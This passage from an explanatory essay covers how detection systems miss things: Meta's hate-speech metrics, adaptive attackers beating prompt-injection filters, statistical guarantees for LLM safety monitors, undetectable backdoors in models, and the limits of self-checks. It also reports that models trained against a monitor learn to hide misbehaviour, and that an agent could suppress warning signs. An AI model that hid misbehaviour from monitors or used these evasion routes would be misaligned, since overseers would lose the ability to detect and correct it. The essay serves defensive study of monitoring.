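So the proactive rate shows what share of the removed posts the company found before users reported them. The critics were right that it can't show how much hate speech the company missed. Rosen said that people were misconstruing the metric, but the company had encouraged the mistake. Meta still describes the rate as "an indicator of how effectively we detect violations", though it says on the same page that the rate leaves out violations it didn't detect.

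The leaked estimates come closest to s. Their accuracy depends on how well employees could estimate the total amount of hate speech, including what nobody removed. They also leave out the posts that Facebook showed to fewer people. Their units vary too. The Journal described the 2% as a share of views, while the complaint filed on Haugen's behalf, according to CBS News, quoted an internal study's estimate that Facebook acted on about 2% of the hate speech on the platform. A company that quickly removed the few posts about to reach millions of people could score much higher by views than by posts.

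Prevalence, in Facebook's sense, covers only what users saw after the company filtered content, so it is closer to the missed share, π(1 − s), than to π. Facebook (2019) explained that people may see harmful content because nobody detects or reports it, because detection or review comes too late, or because a reviewer makes the wrong decision, and the figure combines all of these cases.

Prevalence was the better measure of what users were exposed to, as Rosen argued, but it doesn't reveal s either. Prevalence would be about 0.05% if hate speech would otherwise have made up 0.5% of views and Facebook prevented 90% of those views, or if it would have made up 0.0515% and Facebook prevented 3%. Rosen credited much of the fall of almost half in prevalence to better AI systems, but a drop in hateful posting would have had the same effect.

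A small percentage can still mean many views. When Facebook introduced the measure in 2020, the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, calculated that hate speech could be getting as many as 10 billion views a week (Fortune, 2020). Facebook replied that the figures shouldn't be used to make assumptions about the average user's experience.

### How Meta reports now

Meta still publishes prevalence, the proactive rate and the number of items it acts on, now twice a year. It has added precision, the share of its enforcement actions that were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Precision comes from a sample of the content Meta acted on, so it measures false alarms but not misses.

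The proactive rate has changed for reasons unrelated to detection. Until late 2023, when a user reported a post, Meta treated the comments beneath it as reported too. It then began counting only comments that users had reported directly, and the proactive rate rose for several types of violation, according to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*. Other platforms also use the measure. In July 2026 a TikTok executive told an Australian royal commission on antisemitism that the company had made 98% of its first-quarter removals in Australia before any user reported the content, according to Information Age's *Meta, TikTok grilled at Antisemitism Royal Commission*.

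Meta estimates prevalence by sampling content views and having people label what was on the screen. If two reviewers disagree, a third decides. This measurement is external to the detectors because the sample includes posts they let through. It covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for over 90% of views, but not private conversations. The accounting firm EY assessed the figures for the last quarter of 2021 and cautioned, in its opinion in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), that different acceptable measurement techniques can give materially different results.

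The result also depends on the labels. Late in 2025 the estimated prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributed to better training and procedures for reviewers. The same report announced that Meta would start using AI to help measure prevalence. If the AI that labels the sample misses some of the same violating posts as the systems that remove posts, the estimate will leave those posts out.

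A large change in Meta's enforcement has since shown how hard it is to interpret these figures together. In January 2025 the company limited its proactive searches mainly to severe violations, began to rely more on user reports for the rest, and raised the thresholds of its automated systems. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said at the time that "we're going to catch less bad stuff". The number of hate-speech items Facebook acted on fell 79%, from 5.8 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. That drop alone does not show that hate speech became less common. When the royal commission asked Benjamin Good, Meta's director of core policy, for a plausible explanation, he answered "I truly don't know", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

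Good also told the commission that prevalence had stayed low. The Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* argues that cutting removals so much with little effect on prevalence "should not be possible" unless Meta had been removing posts that nobody would have seen, or the metric fails to capture what users see. Another possibility is that removals had been preventing only a small share of hate-speech views. If they had been preventing 5%, the top of the range in the leaked estimates, cutting removals by 79% would have increased the remaining views by only about 4%. A prevalence of 0.020%, roughly the level Shepparton News reported from Good's testimony, would have become 0.021%, and Meta's rounding to hundredths of a percent would have hidden the change. If removals had been preventing half the views, prevalence would have risen to about 0.036%.

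The flat figure therefore fits the leaked estimates better than it fits a highly sensitive detector. This is weak evidence, because the estimates were several years old and Meta changed its hate-speech rules at the same time. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) noted that the new rules permitted some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people. Reviewers would no longer count those posts as hate speech, which could hide a rise.

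### Separating prevalence from sensitivity

For the monitor with 100 confirmed attacks in a million sessions, one more measurement could separate π from s. If staff planted 200 test attacks and the monitor caught 20, s would be about 10% and the total number of real attacks about 1,000, provided that the real attacks resembled the planted ones. Staff could instead examine a random sample of 10,000 silent sessions. Finding 9 attacks would suggest about 900 misses among all 997,900, again giving a total of about 1,000. They could also use a second source, such as customer complaints. If customers reported 50 attacks and the monitor had flagged 5 of them, the estimate of s would again be 10%, provided that customers were no more likely to notice the attacks the monitor catches than the ones it misses.

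The ADL tried a version of the first approach on Instagram. Its researchers found 253 accounts and posts that they considered hateful or extremist and reported them through Instagram's ordinary user reporting system. Instagram removed 19, or about 7.5%, according to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* (2026). The test measures how Instagram handles reports, not how well its automated systems find such material, and it relies on the ADL's judgement of what should come down. But the denominator of the 7.5% figure includes the 234 items that stayed up, which Meta's proactive rate would leave out.

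## Attacks that differ from those used in testing

An operator can estimate s by planting test attacks, but the estimate depends on which attacks they plant. Most detectors catch some kinds of attack far more often than others. A detector that did well in testing can therefore perform badly in use if real attackers favour the kinds it tends to miss.

### Sensitivity as a weighted average

Suppose that attacks come in several kinds. If kind i makes up a share qᵢ of all attacks, and the detector catches a share sᵢ of that kind, its overall sensitivity is

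s = Σ qᵢsᵢ

where Σ means adding up the results for all the kinds. Here is an invented detector facing two different mixes of attacks:

| Kind of attack | Share caught | Share of test attacks | Share of later attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 60% | 5% |
| B | 95% | 35% | 5% |
| C | 20% | 5% | 90% |
| **Overall sensitivity** | | **94%** | **28%** |

The detector catches the same share of each kind of attack in both cases, but its silence is much weaker evidence of safety in the second. If 5% of messages are attacks and the false alarm rate is 2%, silence lowers the chance that a message is an attack to 0.3% with the test mix, but only to 3.7% with the later one. The detector also missed four out of five attacks of kind C during the test, but they were too rare to affect the average much. If the testers had left out kind C, they would have measured a sensitivity of about 98%.

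Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) published a real breakdown of this sort in *CURA*. Their monitor checked an AI agent operating a desktop computer for ordinary failures, not attacks. The agent failed 71 of 361 tasks, and the monitor raised an alarm during 30 of those failures, or 42%. It caught 17 of the 28 failures on tasks that involved several applications, but only 2 of the 9 in a web browser and none of the 5 in a media player or word processor. If there had been 28 browser failures and 9 multi-application ones, with the same detection rate for each type of task, overall sensitivity would have been about 32%.

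The monitor responds to signs that the agent is struggling, such as long runs and repeated actions. Most of the failures it missed ended quickly and showed few of these signs. Five failures are too few to establish that the monitor consistently misses failures in the last two applications, because a monitor that caught 45% of such failures would miss five in a row about one time in twenty.

### How attackers change the mix

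The mix of attacks or failures can change without anyone intending it. A company may install new software or give its AI agent different work, and the detector may then do better or worse. Attackers shift the mix toward attacks the detector misses, because they drop methods that get caught and repeat those that work.

Suppose attackers begin with the test mix above. In each later round, they use each kind of attack in proportion to how many of that kind got through in the previous round. Of 1,000 attacks in the first round, about 6 of kind A, 18 of kind B and 40 of kind C get through, so kind C makes up 63% of the second round.

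| Round | Kind A | Kind B | Kind C | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 35% | 5% | 94% |
| 2 | 9% | 28% | 63% | 48% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 3% | 97% | 22% |

This can happen even if the attackers don't understand the detector, as long as they know which attempts worked. They often do, for example because the stolen data arrives. With 1,000 attacks in every round, the number caught falls from about 937 to 481 and then 221, and the defenders could mistake this decline for attackers giving up.

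In this model, the miss rate rises after each round by

V / (1 − s)

where V is the variance of the miss rates of the different kinds, weighted by how common each kind is. In the first round V is 0.0289 and 1 − s is 0.0635, so the miss rate rises by about 46 percentage points. A detector that caught 94% of every kind would have a V of zero, and attackers would gain nothing by switching. Two detectors with the same average can therefore hold up very differently against people who learn from their attempts.

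The detector's worst-case sensitivity is the lowest of the sᵢ, which is 20% here. It is a better guide than the average when attackers can choose freely. The average is adequate when the mix doesn't change in response to the detector, as in bowel screening, where introducing a test doesn't change the growths. Many security problems fall in between, because some attackers never adapt and others have aims that kind C can't achieve. The real worst case may also be lower than 20%, since attackers can invent a kind D that nobody has tested.

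Training can have a similar effect on an AI system without any outside attacker. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that models can learn to hide misbehaviour from a monitor, so the monitor raises fewer alarms while the misbehaviour continues. Kumar and colleagues cite this work and recommend never training an agent against its own monitor.

### Defences re-tested by attackers who adapt

Image recognition researchers ran into this problem before language models became widespread. An attacker can change a picture too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. By 2017 several teams had proposed ways to detect such pictures. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors, first with attacks that took no account of the detector and then with attacks aimed at it. Even in the first test, six were much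 less effective than their developers believed, and all ten failed the second.

One detector caught 99% of pictures produced by simple attacks. When Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack, also not aimed at the detector, the best version of the detector they could train caught 81% and raised false alarms on 28% of unaltered pictures. Another detector caught 98.5% of manipulated pictures when the attacker ignored it, but every attack aimed at it succeeded. Even an attacker who knew how the developers had trained it, but had no access to the finished detector, succeeded 98% of the time. A third detector relied on a quirk of the handwritten digits used to test it, and the difference it measured disappeared on a collection of small colour photographs.

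Eight years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same problem when they re-tested twelve defences for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the original evaluations had reported almost no successful attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. For MetaSecAlign, a specially trained model, the success rate rose from a published 2% to 96%. DataSentinel's developers had reported that their detector missed almost nothing, but the new attacks got past it in every case.

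Four of the twelve defences were filters like the one guarding the company's email assistant. The table shows how they performed on AgentDojo benchmark tasks when they protected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack used the same template throughout.

| Filter | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median tries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
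| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

These success rates differ from the filters' miss rates. An attack succeeds only if the filter misses it and the model then obeys the planted instructions, so some missed attacks still fail. The adaptive attack also had up to 800 tries at each task, and Nasr and colleagues counted it as successful if any try worked. A filter that independently caught 95% of attempts would let at least one through in 45 tries about 90% of the time, even if the attacker learned nothing from earlier tries. The 94% for Prompt Guard therefore means that a persistent attacker nearly always succeeds eventually, not that the filter misses 94% of attempts.

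PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but the system completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without a filter. Nasr and colleagues doubted that the filters would still resist attacks once tuned to an acceptable false alarm rate. Liu's results support that doubt, since PIGuard caught only 2.1% of attacks when Liu limited its false alarms to 1%.

The automated results understate what determined attackers can do, even though the automated attack could see how the filter scored each attempt, which a stranger sending emails normally can't. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 people, who weren't told which defences, if any, were in place. In the 29 scenarios that both the competitors and the automated attack tried, at least one competitor succeeded in every one, while the automated attack succeeded in 69%. The defences date from 2025 or earlier,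 so newer filters may be better, but a low success rate for old attacks wouldn't be enough to show that.

### Guarantees on the miss rate

Some researchers have tried to replace a measured average with a statistical guarantee. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe a method for monitors that score a language model's output as the model produces it. The operator chooses the highest acceptable miss rate, ε, and collects n cases that people have labelled as unsafe. The operator then sets the threshold so that the monitor raises as few alarms as possible while satisfying

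(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where k is the number of labelled cases it misses. With 199 labelled attacks and a limit of 5%, the monitor may miss at most 9 of them.

To see why this works, suppose we add one future attack to the 199 and rank all 200 from least to most suspicious by the monitor's scores. If the future attack comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to land in any of the 200 positions. The monitor misses it only if it lands in one of the ten least suspicious positions, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%.

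The method needs at least 19 labelled attacks for a 5% limit, because with fewer, even a threshold that catches every labelled attack doesn't satisfy the formula. The guarantee is also an average over the sets of labelled attacks that the operator might have collected, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that misses more than 5% of attacks. Schirmer and colleagues give a stricter version that limits the chance of this. If a threshold just catches all n labelled attacks, the chance that its real miss rate exceeds 5% is at most 0.95^n. Getting that chance below 5% takes 59 labelled attacks.

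Neither version limits false alarms, and a monitor with uninformative scores can meet a strict limit on misses only by raising alarms on nearly everything. Schirmer and colleagues tested their guarantee on misses using mathematical solutions, counting wrong ones as unsafe. The miss rate stayed within the chosen limits, but strict limits produced many false alarms. The test included no attacks or other attempts to get past the monitor.

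The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. In the example with three kinds of attack, an operator whose labelled attacks had the same mix as the test could correctly certify a miss rate below 7%. After the change to the later mix, the same threshold would miss 72% of attacks. An attacker who keeps using whatever gets through also breaks the assumption, because the threshold then influences which attacks come next.

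The operator can strengthen the guarantee by applying it to each kind of attack separately. If the monitor misses no more than 5% of each of A, B and C, it misses no more than 5% of any mixture of them, so attackers gain little by switching between them, though the guarantee still doesn't cover kind D. The operator then needs enough labelled examples of every kind, including the rare ones, and must lower the threshold until the monitor catches nearly all attacks of kind C, which may cause many false alarms.

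Kumar and colleagues instead certified a limit on their monitor's false alarm rate. The monitor adds up warning signs as the agent works and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. They set the threshold using only runs in which the agent succeeded, so that with 95% confidence no more than 10% of successful runs would trigger an alarm. To check this, they randomly split the successful runs 200 times, each time setting the threshold on some runs and testing it on the others. The false alarm rate exceeded 10% in 4.5% of the splits, close to the 5% the method allows.

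This certificate doesn't depend on what failures or attacks look like, so it remains valid if they change. For the same reason, it puts no limit on misses, and the certified monitor caught only 42% of failures. Kumar and colleagues measured that figure on an agent that wasn't trying to avoid detection, and they warn that an agent with a reason to avoid it could easily suppress several of the warning signs.

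The certificate does depend on what successful runs look like. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the model that planned the agent's work with a more capable one and kept the old threshold, the false alarm rate tripled. The monitor also became worse at separating failures from successes. The chance that a failed run scored higher than a successful one fell from about 83% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. Even with no attack, the operator would have needed to recalibrate the threshold after this routine upgrade.

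Kumar and colleagues also tried their approach on a second, much weaker agent. It tended to fail by looping, so repeated actions were among the best predictors of failure. For the stronger agent, repetition predicted failure much less well than the amount of text the agent generated. The combination of signals that worked best for the stronger agent did slightly worse on the weaker one than measuring only the length and effort of a run. An operator who replaces an agent may therefore have to change which signals the monitor uses as well as its threshold.

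### The value of making attacks harder

Defenders can reply that a detector doesn't have to stop every attack to be worth having. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful against opportunistic and unsophisticated attackers, who may never adapt. Suppose 90% of attacks follow the original test mix and the other 10% come from attackers who use only kind C. The invented detector still catches 86% of attacks, but the adaptive attackers account for 8 of the roughly 14 misses per 100 attacks, and they may also do the most damage.

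A detector can also force attackers to use methods that are rarer or take more effort. Against the unprotected Gemini model, the automated attack needed a median of 13 tries before its first success. The four filters raised this to between 21 and 46, or 1.6 to 3.5 times as many. These medians leave out the tasks on which the attack never succeeded. The extra tries could deter someone who writes each attempt by hand for a small reward, but they matter little to someone who can automate the work cheaply. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if an attacker can beat it by running a cluster of ordinary graphics processors for a day.

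Carlini and Wagner found similar limits on how much image detectors hindered attackers. One detector forced attackers to alter handwritten digits almost twice as much as they would have without it, and people could begin to notice the changes. None of the detectors forced attackers to make visible changes to the colour photographs.

How much a detector hinders attackers also depends on what the company does after an alarm. If it only deletes flagged messages, an attacker can keep trying. A filter with a 95% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, will probably let one through within a few dozen. If the company blocks the sender after the first alarm, the attacker has a 5% chance of getting a message through before being blocked. Blocking helps less if attackers can return under new names or practise on their own copy of the filter, where their failed attempts don't appear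 in the company's log.

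## What a system can learn about its own blind spots

The company's job would be easier if its filter could find its own blind spots. Human vision shows why that is difficult. Each eye has an area that detects no light, and most people never notice it.

The eye's blind spot is the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye and the retina has no light-detecting cells. In *Filling in Versus Finding Out* (1992), the philosopher Daniel Dennett quotes a description of the disc as about 6 degrees across, wide enough to hold the images of ten full moons in a row. People see no hole there, even with the other eye closed.

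*Understanding human perception by human-made illusions* describes a simple way to find the eye's blind spot. A person draws an X on a sheet of paper with a black disc to its right. They close the left eye, look at the X with the right eye from about 40 centimetres away, and move their head slightly until the disc disappears. The French physicist Edme Mariotte discovered the blind spot in the seventeenth century with a similar test.

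The test works because the person taking it knows that the disc is on the paper. Someone who had never seen the disc would see only blank paper and have no reason to suspect that anything was missing. The knowledge comes from whoever drew the disc, or from another part of the retina a moment earlier. It does not come through the blind spot, so the test is an external measurement even when someone does it alone.

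### Lacking information and knowing that it is missing

Glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, creates further blind areas. Patient leaflets usually illustrate it with a scene viewed through a black tunnel or covered in black patches. In *How Does Glaucoma Look?*, Crabb, Smith and colleagues (2013) asked 50 patients with glaucoma in both eyes which of six versions of an outdoor scene came closest to what they saw.

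| Version of the scene | Patients who chose it |
|---|---|
| Blurred patches | 27 (54%) |
| Unaltered | 13 (26%) |
| Missing patches, filled in to match their surroundings | 8 (16%) |
| Tunnel with blurred edges | 2 (4%) |
| Tunnel with black edges | 0 |
| Black patches | 0 |

The 13 patients who chose the unaltered scene were completely unaware of their vision loss. Their loss was milder on average, but some patients with similar damage described quite different experiences. All 50 already had a diagnosis, so people with undiagnosed glaucoma are presumably even less aware of their vision loss. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Patients dispel myths about what glaucoma looks like*, many patients with fairly advanced disease think they are doing well because they don't have tunnel vision. Doctors measure the loss with a machine that shows lights at known positions and records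 which ones the patient reports seeing.

To see a black patch in the blind spot, a person would need a signal representing black there. Real Sciences' *Dismantling the witness protection program* recounts Dennett's distinction between lacking a representation of something and representing that it is missing. In his view, the brain doesn't need to paint anything into the gap. He compares this to walking into a room papered with hundreds of identical portraits of Marilyn Monroe. Nobody looks closely at each one, but people still see a wall covered with Marilyns because the visual system concludes that the rest is more of the same.

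Other researchers think the brain does construct something to fill the gap. The brain-imaging study *Extrastriate activity reflects the absence of local retinal input* (2023) is closer to Dennett's view. It found that early visual areas reflected the missing input and suggests that later stages of processing discount the gap. In both accounts, nothing alerts the person to the gap.

Computer logs can fail in the same way. If nobody connected a server to the monitor, the log omits that server and still looks normal. A line reading "no data from server 12 since 09:00" records the gap, so staff can investigate it.

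### A limit set by the available information

A system checking itself can use anything it can read, including its scores, its past alarms and its memory use. Let x stand for one complete set of readings, P(x) for the probability of getting those readings under attack, and Q(x) for their probability without an attack. The total variation distance between P and Q is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where the sum runs over all possible readings. It is 0 if attacks leave the distribution of readings unchanged, and 1 if no reading can occur both with and without an attack.

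Suppose a check raises an alarm with probability a(x) when the readings are x. For most checks a(x) is always 0 or 1. The sensitivity s is then Σ a(x)P(x) and the false alarm rate f is Σ a(x)Q(x), so

s − f = Σ a(x)[P(x) − Q(x)]

≤ Σ [P(x) − Q(x)] over readings where P(x) > Q(x) = TV(P, Q)

The second line drops the negative terms and counts every positive one in full, which can only increase the total. This new total equals the distance because P and Q each add up to 1, so the positive and negative differences balance and the positive ones make up half of the sum of absolute differences.

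Here is an invented example in which a monitor can read only how many new web addresses an AI agent contacts in each session.

| New addresses | Under attack | Without an attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 70% | −20 points |
| One | 30% | 25% | +5 points |
| Two or more | 20% | 5% | +15 points |

The distance is half of 20 + 5 + 15, or 20 percentage points. The check with the largest gap between s and f raises an alarm for one or more new addresses. It catches 50% of attacks and flags 30% of harmless sessions. An operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 5% of harmless sessions would have to wait for two new addresses before raising an alarm, and would catch 20% of attacks. Seeing no new addresses is the most reassuring result, but it lowers a 5% chance of an attack only to 3.6%.

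If the readings have the same distribution with and without an attack, the distance is zero and s equals f. Silence is then worthless, and no self-check built on those readings can help, even with a larger model or a cleverer rule. A new kind of reading might help. With n independent readings, the total distance can be up to n times the distance for one, so a longer history can make small differences noticeable, but it can't help if the distance for one reading is zero.

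The bound also limits what anyone can learn from a filter's verdict on a single message. On BIPIA, Prompt Guard 2 raised an alarm on 10.4% of attacks and about 1% of harmless items, a difference of 9.4 percentage points. No analysis of the verdict alone can increase that difference. The message text may contain much more information, so a better filter could still do well.

The company can't calculate the distance from its own readings alone, because P describes the readings under attack and someone has to know which readings those are.

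### Why no perfect virus detector exists

Complete information does not guarantee correct answers. A virus scanner can read every instruction in a program and still be wrong about whether it is a virus. Cohen (1984) defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by inserting a copy of itself, possibly altered, and proved in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that no scanner can always be right.

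Suppose someone claims to have a perfect virus detector, D. A programmer could write a program that runs D on its own code and does the opposite of what D predicts. If D labels the program a virus, the program infects nothing, so D raised a false alarm. If D labels it harmless, the program infects other programs, so D missed a virus. The same argument works against any proposed detector.

Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* reaches the same conclusion from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish. Evans attaches a virus to an arbitrary program so that the virus runs only once the program has finished. (Evans first redirects the program's own attempts to change files, in case it is already a virus.) A perfect virus detector could then tell whether the program finishes by checking whether the combination ever infects anything. Alan Turing proved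 in the 1930s that no program can tell this for every program, so no perfect virus detector exists.

Cohen thought that for any *particular* virus, some detector could catch it, for example by looking for a marker on the virus's first line. *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (Chess and White, 2000) describes an exception, a single virus that can take so many forms that, for any detector, some possible copy would contradict the detector's verdict. Cohen had already shown that every detector gets some program wrong, and Chess and White showed that one virus is enough to defeat every detector, even if a detector is allowed to report that virus in a program that is really infected with a different one.

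Both results rule out a detector with no misses *and* no false alarms. A detector that always raises an alarm still misses nothing, and the proofs don't establish how many errors a good detector must make. Chess and White thought their result had little immediate practical impact. A scanner that flagged all the contrary programs in their proof would raise some false alarms, but on programs that nobody is likely to have. A buyer can still use the proofs to reject, without testing, a vendor's claim to detect every possible virus with no false alarms.

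Restrictions can also make the problem solvable in principle. Real computers have limited memory, so one could find out whether a program will ever finish by running it until it either finished or returned to an earlier state, after which it would repeat forever. But even a machine with one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states. Spinellis showed that reliably identifying viruses of limited length is NP-complete, which means that it can be done but nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

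Cohen suggested reporting activity that is rare in normal use once it passes a threshold, accepting some misses and false alarms to catch many viruses.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some limits depend on computing power. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company hides a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's decision by slightly altering an application. The company could then sell approvals. The bank tests the model on ordinary applications and finds it accurate, because altered applications almost never occur by chance.

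Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors of this kind are undetectable by any efficient test, meaning one whose running time doesn't grow too fast as the model gets larger. Their first result applies to any model if the bank can only submit inputs and see outputs. It relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the key holder can produce. Without the key, finding even one input on which the altered and original models differ is as hard as forging a signature.

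In the second result, the bank can examine everything, including the training data and all of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Even then, no efficient test can distinguish the altered model from one trained honestly. This result covers only particular kinds of simple network and assumes that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution. For one kind of network, the problem is Continuous Learning With Errors, which is related to the lattice problems behind newer forms of encryption. For another, it is sparse principal component analysis, which involves finding a faint pattern hidden in random data.

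These proofs allow the total variation distance between the two models to be large. That distance limits how well any test can tell the models apart, but practical tests may fall well short of the limit. The models might therefore be easy to tell apart with unlimited computing power, even though no practical test could do it.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, made the distance between honest and altered models small for a class of deeper networks. The first layer of these networks compresses n input numbers into m using fixed random weights. Ignoring slower-growing factors, the distance is about √(m/n), so heavy compression leaves little difference for any test to detect, however much computing power it uses. The backdoor gives its owner pairs of different inputs that produce almost the same output. An auditor with unlimited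 computing power could find such pairs too, but honest models also contain them, so finding one would not prove tampering.

A backdoor can be undetectable without giving its owner much power. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, based on Continuous Learning With Errors, someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger ways to fool the model.

Many backdoors studied in language models are also easier to recover. Attackers often plant them by adding examples with chosen responses to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender can recover backdoors that enter training only through those responses, given the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. The training process has to learn the rule that triggers such a backdoor in order to install it, so the defender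 can repeat the process and learn the rule too.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success at installing the rule and the defender's success at recovering it rose together when the rule was learnable, and both failed when it was cryptographically hard to learn. But the defender needs inputs already known to set off the backdoor. Kaneko expects these to come from red teams or investigations after an incident, so recovery still starts from outside evidence.

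### Filters that are weaker than the model they protect

Companies commonly put a small filter in front of a large model because running a second large model on every message would be slow and expensive. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that some models can't be protected this way. Their main result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. A model with enough time can act on instructions that look harmless to any much faster filter. Ball and colleagues also proved results for slower filters and for filters that check the model's answers.

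| What the filter checks | How long the filter may run | What the model is like | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Much less time than the model | Can solve the puzzle | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Prompts | Any polynomial time | Shares a secret key with the attacker | One-way functions exist |
| Prompts | Any polynomial time | Has a public key that the attacker uses | Public-key encryption exists |
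| Answers | Longer than the model, within polynomial time | Gives harmful answers that look like safe ones | Time-lock puzzles exist |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Public-key encryption lets anyone encrypt a message that only the holder of a private key can read. "Polynomial time" is the formal term for "efficient". A filter limited to polynomial time can be slower than the model but cannot break the encryption.

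Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. They concede that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, but argue that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before. In 2016, for example, someone stole more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that had looked like a theoretical edge case.

The proofs rule out a general guarantee that filtering will make any untrusted model safe. Each one shows that *some* model exists for which filtering fails, so they do not establish how often a particular filter will miss attacks on a particular model. Prompt Guard 2 missed 30.6% of the attacks in Liu's AgentDojo test, which were ordinary planted instructions that used no cryptography. The result about prompts does not rule out checking answers. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this is easy when harmful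 answers are easy to recognise, and their result about answers covers cases where they aren't.

An operator could also give the filter as much computing power as the model has. Ball and colleagues object that someone would then have to make sure the filter was safe, and that a trustworthy filter of that strength might as well replace the model.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a backdoor without first detecting it to washing germs off your hands without seeing them.

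A simple example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers on a fixed cycle, like the hours on a clock. It gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To calculate x + y, a user picks a random number u and asks the program for x + u and y − u. The user then asks it to add the two answers, since (x + u) + (y − u) = x + y. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time.

That is worse than the program's usual 85%, but the errors no longer depend only on x and y. If the program gets 2 + 3 wrong once, it will get it wrong every time, whereas the new method uses different random inputs on each attempt. If the user repeats the method 101 times and takes the most common answer, the chance of error falls to about 1% or less, even though the user never finds out which sums the program gets wrong.

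Goldwasser and colleagues extended the idea to machine-learning models whose correct answers nearly follow mathematical patterns, such as linear or polynomial functions. The model has to be accurate on average, which the user can test. The user also needs a way to work out the correct answer to one question from the correct answers to other, random questions. Nobody knows how to do that for an email filter, because the correct verdicts on random emails don't determine whether a new one contains an attack. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their 2024 results as preliminary.

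### What self-checks can do

Self-checks are good at finding missing inputs. If the mail server numbers the day's messages from 1 to 4,000 and the filter receives only 3,950 of them, it can report that 50 went unexamined. The check works because the numbering shows what should have arrived. The check wouldn't reveal a second mail route that bypassed the numbering. Similarly, in the CISA case, a list of protected machines wouldn't have revealed that the web server was missing from it.

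A filter can also flag inputs that score close to its threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, staff might review everything that scores between 0.3 and 0.5. This effectively adds a second, lower threshold for human review, which catches borderline misses but not attacks that score 0.001.

Experiments on human vision show that confidence can be misplaced where information is missing. In *Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones*, Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues (2017) asked people which of two striped patterns, one of them partly in the blind spot, was the better example of continuous stripes. When the patterns were physically identical, people tended to choose the one partly in the blind spot.

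People are more careful when they can see that something is hidden. *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects* reports low confidence in judgements about partly covered objects. That difference fits Dennett's distinction, since people can see from the covering object that information is missing. These experiments don't establish how software behaves, but filters can also be wrong with high confidence. In Liu's test, PIGuard gave its maximum score to the harmless password message.

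Contradictions provide firmer evidence. Suppose the filter checks each message twice, once as received and once in translation. If it flags only one version, one of the verdicts must be wrong, assuming the translation is accurate. If the verdicts differ on 3% of messages, the two error rates add up to at least 3%, so at least one of them is 1.5% or more. This calculation doesn't require ground truth. However, a contradiction doesn't show whether the error was a miss or a false alarm, and when the verdicts agree, the filter may still have missed an attack in both versions.

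Past mistakes can show that a blind spot exists without showing where it is. Many patients in Crabb and colleagues' study noticed their vision loss through everyday problems such as falls, difficulty reading or losing the cursor on a computer screen.

A company can use the attacks its filter is known to have missed to estimate the chance that the next miss discovered will be of a new kind. Suppose staff sort 20 known misses by kind, and 8 are each the only one of their kind. A formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Turing's, divides the number of one-off cases by the total, which gives 8/20, or 40%. The estimate assumes that future misses will be discovered in the same way as past ones. It does not describe the new kinds, and it leaves out any that nobody ever discovers. Staff also had to learn of the 20 misses from a source other than the filter.

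These checks all assume that the attack hasn't altered the monitor. If the system is a language model, someone also has to measure how accurately it reports its own mistakes.

### Monitors verified against a model of the world

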